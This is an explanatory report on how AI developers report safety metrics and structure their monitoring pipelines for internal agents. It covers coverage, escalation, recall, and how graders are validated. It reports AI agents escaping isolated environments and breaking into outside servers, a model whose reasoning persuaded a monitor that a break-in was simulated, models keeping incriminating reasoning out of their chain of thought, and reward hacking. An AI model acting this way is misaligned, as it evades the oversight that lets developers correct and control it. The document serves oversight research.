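# How AI developers report human review, automated review and safety metrics

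## What AI developers publish about safety, and who does the reviewing

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish figures on how safely their models behave. These may include the share of test questions a model answered within the company's rules, the number of accounts the company closed for misuse, or the share of a model's actions that a second program checked. Each figure depends on many judgements about whether an answer or action was harmful. Readers often cannot tell from the published number whether a person or a program made those judgements, how often the reviewer errs, or what total a percentage is based on.

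### Kinds of disclosure

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with that model on September 3. One of the card's main measures is the "safe completion rate", the share of test conversations in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI built the test from real conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and ran it with the surrounding safeguards switched off, so it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also warns against comparing the scores with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. On September 22, OpenAI corrected the card's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because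 it had misconfigured the earlier run.

In periodic risk reports, a developer makes its case for how large the risks from its models are, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the August 2026 edition, covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133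 million exchanges.

OpenAI publishes some safety scores on a web page called the "safety evaluations hub," which it announced in May 2025. NBC Miami reported that the company promised to keep sharing metrics there. The hub uses two main metrics for disallowed content. "Not_unsafe" is the share of answers free of unsafe output, and "not_overrefuse" is the share of harmless requests that the model carried out. Both are needed because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score for safety.

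Figures on banned accounts concern users rather than models. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. That rate can't be assumed to hold for all 11.4 million bans, because users who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and some of the appeals may concern bans from an earlier period. Anthropic mentions warnings and suspensions as lesser penalties but gives no count of them on the page, nor of users whom its systems flagged but took no action against. A flag can affect how a model responds even if the user isn't banned. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. Developers also publish some user figures because the law requires it, as with Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act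 Transparency Report* (2026).

An incident report describes particular cases of a model behaving badly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed that month, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. These reports give far more detail per case than any table of scores. Anthropic states how many transcripts it searched to find its four incidents, but readers cannot always work out a rate from incident reports. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, quotes OpenAI's caution that the six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs.

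The newest kind of published safety data covers AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) working inside the developer. Anthropic released a first set of numbers in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor screens all the agents' actions, and about 50 cases a week reach a human.

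### What "reviewed" can mean

Human review, in the strict sense, is a judgement by a person who read the material itself, not just a score or summary of it. Automated review is a judgement by a program. Each term covers very different kinds of reviewers.

A small classifier, a program trained to sort material into a few categories, takes little compute and is fast enough to run on everything. Anthropic's child-safety figures are unusual in separating what a classifier found from what other methods found. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A machine-learning classifier found another 2,018, and 193 concerned other matters such as grooming. Anthropic does not account for the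 remaining 254. The figures do not show whether a person looked at the material before Anthropic reported it.

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes four layers in OpenAI's internal system. The first consists of probes, small classifiers that work on the numerical activity inside a model while it runs rather than on text. The second is a language model that receives the conversation along with the watched model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. A language model can apply a long written policy and take context into account, which a small classifier usually can't, but it costs more per case and can be persuaded by the reasoning it reads. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this type on its cybersecurity incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning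 had persuaded the monitor that the break-in was taking place in a simulation.

Human reviewers vary just as much. A contractor works through conversations or rates answers, typically using written instructions. A domain expert, such as a virologist, can judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. An investigator gathers evidence on a single case, such as the account's history or network records. Anthropic tells banned users that its Safeguards team "can further investigate" their case, which suggests that staff do this work. An investigator can also be an AI system. By Diario TI's account, the third layer in OpenAI's system is an AI agent that reconstructs what happened.

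Most real systems combine automated and human review. An older Anthropic policy statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes automated reviews triggered by rules and thresholds, with people auditing the automated systems and deciding edge cases. After Anthropic discovered the gap in its biological-weapons filters, it had its model Claude Sonnet 5 scan the conversation logs it had kept and then manually audited 62 flagged conversations, according to a secondary summary, *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026). Anthropic could truthfully say that it reviewed all of those logs or only the 62 conversations, because "reviewed" can refer to the automated scan or the manual audit.

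The cybersecurity incidents are a larger example of how "scanned" can cover different kinds of review. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts using an agentic search (an AI agent looking through the files) and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, where Anthropic found a fourth incident. Anthropic then expanded the scan to roughly 481 million transcripts. The first pass looked only for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that it picked out. It would be accurate to say that 481 million transcripts were scanned, but about 98% of them were only searched for text that suggested internet access.

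Published text often doesn't make clear whether people or programs did the reviewing. OpenAI states on its hub that an "autograder", a tool that scores outputs automatically, does the grading, and it used the same word in its GPT-4.5 system card of February 2025. But in the section of the Astra card on difficult prompts, OpenAI refers to "graders" without stating whether they are people or programs. Anthropic also doesn't state, on its page on banned accounts, who or what decided the 398,000 appeals.

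### Grading tests and watching real activity

Developers use reviewers for two different jobs. One is grading tests, in which the developer chooses the prompts, the model answers them, and the reviewer gives each answer a verdict. The verdicts add up to a score. A language model used as the reviewer is called an automated grader or LLM judge. Its mistakes raise or lower the score but don't directly harm anyone outside the test.

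The other job is to watch what users and agents do. Here the reviewer is a monitor, which screens live or recorded activity and flags or blocks part of it. Nobody knows beforehand how many harmful cases that activity contains, and a monitor may not see all of it. Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic. A missed case goes ahead, while a false alarm can interrupt harmless work or cause a user to lose an account. OpenAI describes both jobs in the Astra card. The card reports test scores and also describes a monitor for internal use that "pages humans who can stop workloads", and a feature of the coding tool Codex called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks those it classes as unsafe.

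OpenAI reports in the card that it replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with Astra in place of the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had the results labelled for misaligned behaviour. Astra received about 53% fewer flags at the higher severity levels. However, the labelling relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop may therefore come from the labelling missing more misbehaviour. OpenAI saw evasion mainly in tests where it told the model to evade, and Astra also did better on several tests that score its actions, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is less certain.

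### Recall, false positive rate, precision and base rate

Readers need four quantities to judge how accurate a reviewer is and how likely its flags are to be correct. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful.

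Take 10,000 invented conversations, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

The reviewer catches 9 of the 10 harmful conversations. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which comes to about 100. So it flags about 109 conversations, of which 9 are harmful, and its precision is 9 divided by 109, or about 8%. More than nine flags in ten are false alarms, from a reviewer whose two error rates looked respectable. In general:

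precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The low precision here is mostly due to the low base rate. If the same reviewer saw 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful, it would flag 4,500 harmful ones and 50 harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. A developer can therefore check a monitor on a test set full of harmful examples, get an excellent result, and then find that most of its flags on ordinary traffic are false alarms. Cutting the false positive rate helps a good deal. At 0.1% instead of 1%, the reviewer in the table would flag about 19 conversations and be right on 9 of them.

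Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless when harm is rare. The reviewer in the table is right about 99% of the time, but a reviewer that never flagged anything would catch nobody and still be right 99.9% of the time.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. Someone can estimate precision by reading the 109 flagged conversations, but measuring recall requires finding the one harmful conversation among the 9,891 that the reviewer let through, or planting known harmful cases and counting how many are flagged. Both measurements need a reference label for each case, a verdict that everyone agrees to treat as correct, and that verdict also comes from a reviewer. Published figures tend to cover precision. Readers can learn something about wrongly flagged users from Anthropic's 42,000 overturned bans, but nothing about misusers the company never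 noticed.

### Three questions about a published figure

Vague or averaged figures can hide poor performance from readers. A figure such as "109 conversations flagged" could come from an excellent monitor or a poor one, and a single average over many kinds of harm may look fine while the model fails badly on one of them.

Another question is whether developers should have to say who did the reviewing. The case for requiring this seems obvious, because "reviewed" can mean many things. But the statement "a human reviewed this" may not be more informative than a measured error rate, and a developer could comply by having a single contractor approve everything with little scrutiny.

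Published reporting standards do only part of what is needed to make figures comparable between companies and open to checking by outsiders. Two developers can fill in the same form and still count different things, and an outsider needs access to the underlying cases to find that out.

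## How a case passes from automated screening to a human reader

AI agents inside a large developer produce far more activity than its staff could read, so the developer passes the activity through a series of filters, each slower and more expensive per case than the one before. People read only what remains at the end. A published figure usually comes from one point in this pipeline. To interpret a figure such as "100% screened" or "50 cases escalated", readers need to know what happened before and after that point.

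### The stages of a pipeline

The first stage is logging, because nobody can review an action that left no record. But complete records are expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. If the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool use, keeping and processing the logs would become impractically expensive. The bank would also lack some of the data, because other companies hold it and don't share it.

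Next, a monitor screens the activity, either online or offline. An online monitor checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it, but the monitor must work quickly and can only use what has happened so far. An offline monitor reads the transcript (the record of an agent's messages, reasoning and tool use) after the agent has acted. It can take more time and consider a whole session, but the harm may already be done. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported in June that offline risk scores sometimes arrive after engineers have already merged the code. Online screening costs more. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that its real-time classifiers for policy violations can add over 20% to the cost of running a model.

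The monitor flags any case that looks suspicious enough. When harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, so a second program usually re-examines the flagged cases and discards most of them. Without a good filter at this stage, false alarms can overwhelm human reviewers, as they do security teams in ordinary companies. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, analysts on those teams face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% report burnout.

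People then read the remaining cases, though not always the original material. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's reviewers read roughly thirty summaries a week. A person who reads a summary written by a program can catch a wrong conclusion but not a fact the program left out, so this is not human review in the strict sense.

In the last stage, someone with the authority to act on the case decides whether to do so, for example by blocking an action, pausing a workload or repairing a safeguard. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI looked for such people in the public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Help Net Security. They found no named person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. One named role could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was finished, but they found no role that could withdraw the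 approval. The companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly.

### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

The most detailed public numbers on such a pipeline come from a post Anthropic published on September 17, 2026. It covers how much of the company's AI research Claude does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The oversight figures come from two systems, one online and one offline.

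The online system covers Anthropic's most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action these agents take before it is executed, usually within seconds. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, which is at least 21,000 in total, or nearly 700 a day.

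The offline system looks at transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people, so about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, and automated review alone handles the rest.

| Stage | Published figure | What it counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online screening | 100% | Agent actions on the platform | Each action passes a program before it takes effect |
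| Online blocking | 1 in 47,000 | Decisions in August | At least 21,000 blocks in the month |
| Offline flagging | About 100,000 a week | Transcripts | A second program reviews them |
| Human reading | About 50 a week | Highest-priority cases | 1 in 2,000 flagged transcripts |

Dividing the 50 cases by the billion decisions would be misleading, because the online system counts decisions and the offline system counts transcripts, each of which can hold many decisions. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) puts the offline system's flag rate at between one and two cases per thousand. If those are transcripts, the system goes through 50 to 100 million of them a week, and a person receives one in every one to two million. The 50 cases come from the offline system, so the published figures don't show how many of the 21,000 blocked decisions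 a person reviews.

Reading one week's flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would take almost 17,000 hours, or more than 400 full-time readers. Reviewing fifty cases at an hour each would take a little more than one full-time reader. Some automated discarding is unavoidable at this scale, so the quality of the program that discards transcripts matters much more than the diligence of the person who reads the rest.

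The "100%" means that a program checks every action on this platform before it goes ahead. This is an achievement, and the public record suggests it is recent, since in June Help Net Security described the monitoring of coding agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI as offline. The figure doesn't cover human review or Anthropic's other platforms. It also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the monitor recognises, because a monitor that approved everything would still have 100% coverage.

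### Coverage, latency and escalation rate

Anthropic summarizes its oversight in three measures. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's post, describes them as the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor (coverage), how fast the review happens (latency), and the share that the monitor blocks (escalation rate). A company can easily compute all three from its own logs, and other developers could compute them the same way, because none requires knowing which actions were actually harmful. For the same reason, the measures can't establish whether the monitoring works.

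Developers measure coverage by volume, but the danger may be concentrated in a small part of the traffic. Help Net Security reported in June 2026 that OpenAI monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with review arriving about 30 minutes later. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors. The 99.9% figure could still have been correct, because the total didn't include evaluations.

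Outside evaluators now treat monitoring coverage and detection as separate claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims that a developer should be able to defend to evaluators working inside the company. One is that monitors run in all internal deployment contexts. Another is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment, meaning agents operating inside the company but outside its control. A developer could easily establish the first claim while having almost no evidence for the second.

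Reported latency depends on which events mark the start and end of the measurement. The start could be the agent's first harmful action, the monitor's first alert, or the case's arrival in someone's queue, and these can be hours apart. The end could be a program's verdict, a person's first look, or the end of the harmful activity. Any average is also biased because undetected cases have no detection time and are left out, so a monitor that finds only the obvious cases can have a very low average latency.

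The escalation rate is the hardest of the three to interpret. Infobae reports that Anthropic describes individual agents as rarely misbehaving. One block in 47,000 decisions is consistent with that description, but very different numbers of harmful decisions could produce the same rate. Two invented cases, each with about 21,000 blocks in a billion decisions, illustrate this. In the first, 1,000 decisions are harmful, and the monitor blocks all of them along with about 20,000 harmless ones, so about 95% of its blocks are wrong. In the second, 100,000 decisions are harmful, and the monitor blocks 20,000 of them plus about 1,000 harmless ones, so its blocks are nearly always right but it misses 80,000 harmful decisions.

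The number of cases sent to people is ambiguous. Mint's wording, "about 50 of the highest-priority cases", suggests that the system ranks cases and passes on the top ones. If that number depends on how many cases staff have time to read, it would stay near 50 even if misbehaviour doubled. But if every case above a fixed severity goes to a person, a rise from 50 to 100 would be a warning. Anthropic could resolve this by explaining in one sentence how it sets the cut-off.

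### Traffic that monitors only sample

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which uses data up to July 15, describes a less complete system than the September post does. Diario TI reports that the company reviewed internal transcripts after the fact, using models weaker than the ones being monitored. Anthropic argued that most high-risk internal use took place on monitored surfaces but published no percentages. Some traffic was covered only by the 0.2% sample.

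The two documents are consistent. The September figure of 100% describes online screening on one platform in August, and the 0.2% describes after-the-fact review of other traffic up to mid-July. Read separately, though, the documents give very different impressions of how closely Anthropic watches its models.

The sampled traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* gives the numbers needed to work out what such a sample could have found. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs and identified six affected runs, about one in 23,500. A random 0.2% sample of those runs would contain about 282. The chance that it includes at least one of the six is

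1 − (1 − 0.002)⁶ ≈ 0.012

or roughly 1.2%. For an even chance of including one, Anthropic would have had to sample about 11% of the runs, and for a 90% chance about 32%. And this counts only whether the affected run is in the sample, not whether the monitor would then have recognised the problem.

Small samples are good for estimating how often common things happen. If reviewers found no sign of a problem in 282 randomly chosen runs, they could be fairly confident that it affected fewer than about 1% of all runs. But 1% would have meant 1,400 runs, and a handful was enough to do real damage. To catch rare and serious events, a developer needs to screen every run, even if only with a light check. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. According to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*, it built a real-time classifier that looks for attempts to escape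 a test environment and for unexpected internet access, and can block the action and alert a person.

### OpenAI's layers and its human responders

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the company's own pipeline, which it expanded considerably after the Hugging Face incident. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model receives rewards for good results), every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. Diario TI reports that the system also covers all internal traffic of the coding tool Codex and "most" workloads of the models that OpenAI ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking.

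OpenAI has tuned the activation probes, the layer that uses the least compute, to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. It also passes a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag to the later layers, because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. This is sensible because the sample lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss, although each missed case has only a one in twenty chance of being in it. If the later layers found three serious cases in the 5%, OpenAI could infer that the probes had missed about 60 in total, plus any that the later layers also failed to recognise.

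Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the language model in the second layer. The model reviews this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

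If the reviewing model finds something suspicious, an investigative agent takes over. It can go through the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI runs security investigators, which look for incidents that call for intervention, and alignment investigators, which look for behaviour worth studying even when nothing is at immediate risk. On sensitive workloads, a further layer compares the transcript with network logs, system telemetry and past incidents. The network logs provide a check on the agent's own account of what it was doing, which the other reviewers depend on heavily.

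The security investigator, a program, then decides whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts typically reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, and some critical ones pause the workload automatically. NDTV Profit notes that this applies "when paging is enabled". Diario TI reports that paging was off for internal Codex traffic at the end of October, and that outside frontier training it worked only during office hours. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it monitored all internal Codex traffic, but readers would be wrong to infer that a serious alert there would promptly reach someone.

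OpenAI offers two pieces of evidence on speed. It replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened the monitors because of this incident, so the replay was about the easiest test they could face. Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning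 while it strengthened containment. This single case shows that the pipeline can work from end to end, but not how often it does.

When a monitor flags misbehaviour in a training sample, OpenAI deliberately leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training, because a penalty could teach the model to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Similarly, Anthropic doesn't train its models against the monitor that looks for reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) in its training data.

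### When the human reader works for the customer

OpenAI has adapted its internal monitoring for some external uses of its most capable models, but it does not routinely send flagged cases from those uses to its own reviewers. Instead, where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams.

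Anthropic has built a comparable arrangement for customers who don't allow it to retain their data. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the older safeguards for these customers checked each request separately, which doesn't work well against an attack spread over many requests that each look harmless. In the new system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud space and Anthropic's automated monitors look for patterns across them. When the monitors find one, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can retrieve.

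The Safety Case contains neither the prompts nor the responses. Only the customer's employees can read the conversations, which they have to look up in their own storage; staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot. This protects privacy but complicates the statistics. Anthropic could count the Safety Cases its monitors create, but it would need customers to report back to know how many flagged a real problem. A future figure for "cases escalated to human review" could easily combine cases that a specialist at Anthropic read in full with notices that a customer never opened.

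### End-to-end recall

The figure that readers most need is the share of harmful cases that get all the way through the pipeline and that the person at the end recognises as harmful. This is end-to-end recall, and it is the product of the recall at each stage. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful cases, a second program keeps 80% of those, and human readers recognise 70% of what reaches them, then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

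so the pipeline finds about half. No single stage looks bad, and the total is a coin toss.

Developers accept the loss because the second program removes most of the monitor's false flags. In a larger invented example, 100 of a million transcripts are harmful. The monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 10,000, and the second program wrongly keeps 1% of those, about 100.

| After this stage | Harmful cases left | Harmless cases left | Share that is harmful |
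|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Monitor | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second program | 72 | about 100 | 42% |
| Human reader recognises harm | about 50 | – | – |

The second program wrongly discards 18 harmful cases, but it reduces what people must read from over 10,000 transcripts to about 172, nearly half of which are harmful. Without it, the readers would have to rush through the 10,000 or leave most of them unread, and they would probably miss more than 18 harmful cases. The discarding stage can therefore be worth having, but the published figure should count the harmful cases it discards.

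Multiplying the recall of each stage gives the exact end-to-end recall only if each stage is measured on the cases that the previous stage passed along. Developers may find it easier to test each stage separately on the same full set of harmful cases, but then the product is only an estimate, because the stages often catch the same cases. Suppose two programs and the human readers, tested this way, have recall of 90%, 80% and 70%. If both programs pass along every case the readers would recognise, end-to-end recall is 70%. If no case is missed by more than one stage, it is 40%. The actual figure could be anywhere in that range, and measuring it requires sending test cases through the whole pipeline.

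The result should also be multiplied by coverage, the share of harmful cases (not of all traffic) that the monitor receives. Coverage of 99.9% barely changes the result, but if a developer randomly samples 0.2% of traffic, the 50% in the example falls to 0.1%.

Anthropic has published recall figures for one stage of a different pipeline, which screens conversations with users. In this stage, called self-assessment, Claude judges each conversation for potential harm right after responding and writes a short note with a category and a priority level. The notes mark conversations for later review and don't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment identifies 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false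 positive rate of 1%.

This is more than most developers disclose, but the 78% measures agreement between two automated reviewers, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both miss. If the expensive classifier catches 80% of truly harmful conversations and self-assessment finds 78% of those, then self-assessment finds at least 62% of all harmful conversations. It may also find some of the 20% that the classifier missed, so its true recall would be between 62% and 82%. Narrowing that range would require labels from a third source. To get the recall of the whole process, the result would still have to be multiplied by the recall of the later stages.

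### GovAI's criticism of the published figures

In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), the AI governance research organisation GovAI examined what Anthropic and OpenAI report about their offline monitoring. It concluded that outsiders cannot assess from the public information how effective the monitoring is overall.

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks. GovAI objects that this measures only the start of the pipeline, because later filters can discard a transcript that the monitor flagged. In the example above, a developer reporting this way would publish 90%, although only 72% of the attacks reached a person and people recognised only 50%. The published figure leaves out a lot of discarding at Anthropic,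 where one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person. Most of the discarded transcripts are surely harmless, but the filters discard nearly 100,000 a week, so even a small harmful share could amount to many transcripts.

OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is 100% recall on the cases employees noticed, but GovAI objects that those may be only the obvious ones. Suppose that agents misbehaved 100 times and employees noticed the ten most blatant cases. A monitor that caught only those ten would get the same perfect score as one that caught all 100. The result does rule out a monitor that misses what an ordinary colleague would notice, but it is little evidence that the monitor catches subtle misbehaviour, which is the reason for having one.

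*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes five recommendations. The first three are that companies report the factors of end-to-end recall: the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that the automated stages together send to human review, and the fraction of those attacks that human reviewers then escalate. An outsider could multiply the last two to get the pipeline's recall where it runs, and use the first to see where it doesn't run. In July, the breakdown by deployment type would have shown the gap in monitoring of evaluations at both companies.

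GovAI's remaining recommendations are that companies report the time between an attack and its detection, and make their synthetic attacks similar to the attacks they fear. Measuring from the attack includes any delay before the first alert, which is missed when timing starts at the alert. OpenAI's figure of 30 minutes from the escape in its replay is measured this way, but it covers only one incident. GovAI recognises that realism is the scheme's weak point. If the synthetic attacks are cruder than real ones, every recall figure computed from them will be too high, and a company can raise its score by writing easier tests.

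A company could produce the missing numbers with little extra reading. If it added five synthetic attacks a week to the 50 or so cases its staff already review, it would have 260 results after a year. If reviewers recognised 70% of them, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. Measuring the automated stages needs no human reading, since the company only has to count how many planted transcripts those stages pass on. The hard part is writing attacks that are realistic enough. Park similarly says that outsiders would need published detection rates for known misbehaviour and independent adversarial testing to verify Anthropic's oversight figures. Anthropic has said that it plans to have outside evaluators work within the company and monitor metrics like these.

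### Oversight that transcripts don't capture

A developer could have excellent end-to-end recall and still be losing oversight of its own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The paper's term "oversight gap" refers to the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can narrow this gap because AI agents leave detailed logs and can be monitored constantly, which people would not tolerate. It can also widen the gap, because agents produce more code and more experiments than people did, and researchers who stop doing the hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

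To track the gap, Chan and colleagues propose several metrics that don't depend on monitors. Companies could most easily start by recording how far they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and what permissions they give to AI systems. Counting the incidents in which an AI system subverts oversight takes somewhat more effort. The most demanding metric is the retrospective review of oversight effectiveness, in which a company rechecks AI-generated work for defects that its earlier checks missed. This review comes closest to measuring recall on real cases, so it would add the most to what Anthropic and OpenAI now publish. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the metrics together. It would be a serious concern, for example, if a company relied on AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work. They accept that companies may have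 to share some metrics only with auditors or key government officials, to protect commercially sensitive information or staff privacy.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how fast the need for oversight can grow. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Human reviewers in the monitoring pipeline went from reading roughly 30 summaries a week, as reported in June, to about 50 cases a week. The comparison is loose because a summary and a case may be different things and because Anthropic also added the online monitor. But programs did nearly all of the additional reviewing over those months, and whether that was enough depends on detection rates for the whole pipeline.

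## How the errors of an automated grader change a reported score

When an automated grader scores a safety test, it passes some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. When harmful answers are rare, the harmless ones it flags can make up much of the reported score. A developer can correct the score for both kinds of mistake only if it knows how often the grader makes each one.

### From an answer to a percentage

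The developer writes a rubric that defines what counts as harmful. A script then puts the rubric, the user's request and the model's answer into one prompt and sends it to the grader. The grader returns a verdict in a fixed format, and the script counts the verdicts.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a study of how well models retain their safety behaviour, uses a grader that gives each answer several scores, including whether it refused and how usable any harmful content is, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (step-by-step detail that a bad actor could use directly). The researchers pick a threshold on this usability scale and report the share of 520 test prompts whose answers reach it. A lower threshold would give a higher rate from the same scores. The script also sends the grader only the first 4,000 characters of each answer, so harmful detail after that point can't affect the scores.

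*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses a rubric that labels each answer harmful or safe. An answer is harmful only if it contains concrete, usable information that helps with the request. Partial help counts if someone could act on it, and adding a disclaimer doesn't change the label. An answer that tries to help but contains nothing usable would therefore be labeled safe, whereas a rubric that measured the model's willingness to help would label it harmful. Both rubrics are reasonable, but they would give different percentages for the same model.

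Developers also use their own models as graders. According to Anthropic's *building safeguards for claude*, the company's models grade Claude's answers in its safety evaluations, with human review as an additional check. The value of that check depends on how many answers people read and how often they overrule the grader.

### Checking a grader against people

To validate a grader, the developer compares its verdicts with people's labels for a sample of answers. People should not see the verdicts before they label the answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products and films, the labelling form displayed the grader's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases people's labels towards agreeing with the grader.

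The simplest result to report is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the human reviewers and the grader gave the same verdict. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, the grader matched the researchers' own verdicts on 98.6% of 624 answers. It missed 3 of the 366 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 6 of the 258 safe ones.

A poor grader can still agree with human reviewers on most answers if few of the answers are harmful. For example, if 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the grader flags 10 of them along with 10 harmless answers, it agrees with the reviewers on 980 answers, or 98%. Yet it missed half of the harmful answers, and half of its flags are wrong. A grader that flagged nothing would also have scored 98%.

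Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. It subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the invented sample, the people and the grader each mark 2% of answers as harmful. By chance they would both choose "harmful" 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time and both choose "harmless" 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time, so chance agreement is 96.08%. Kappa is then

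(0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The grader that passed everything would get 0. The grader in *When Do Model Internals Help?* would get about 0.97.

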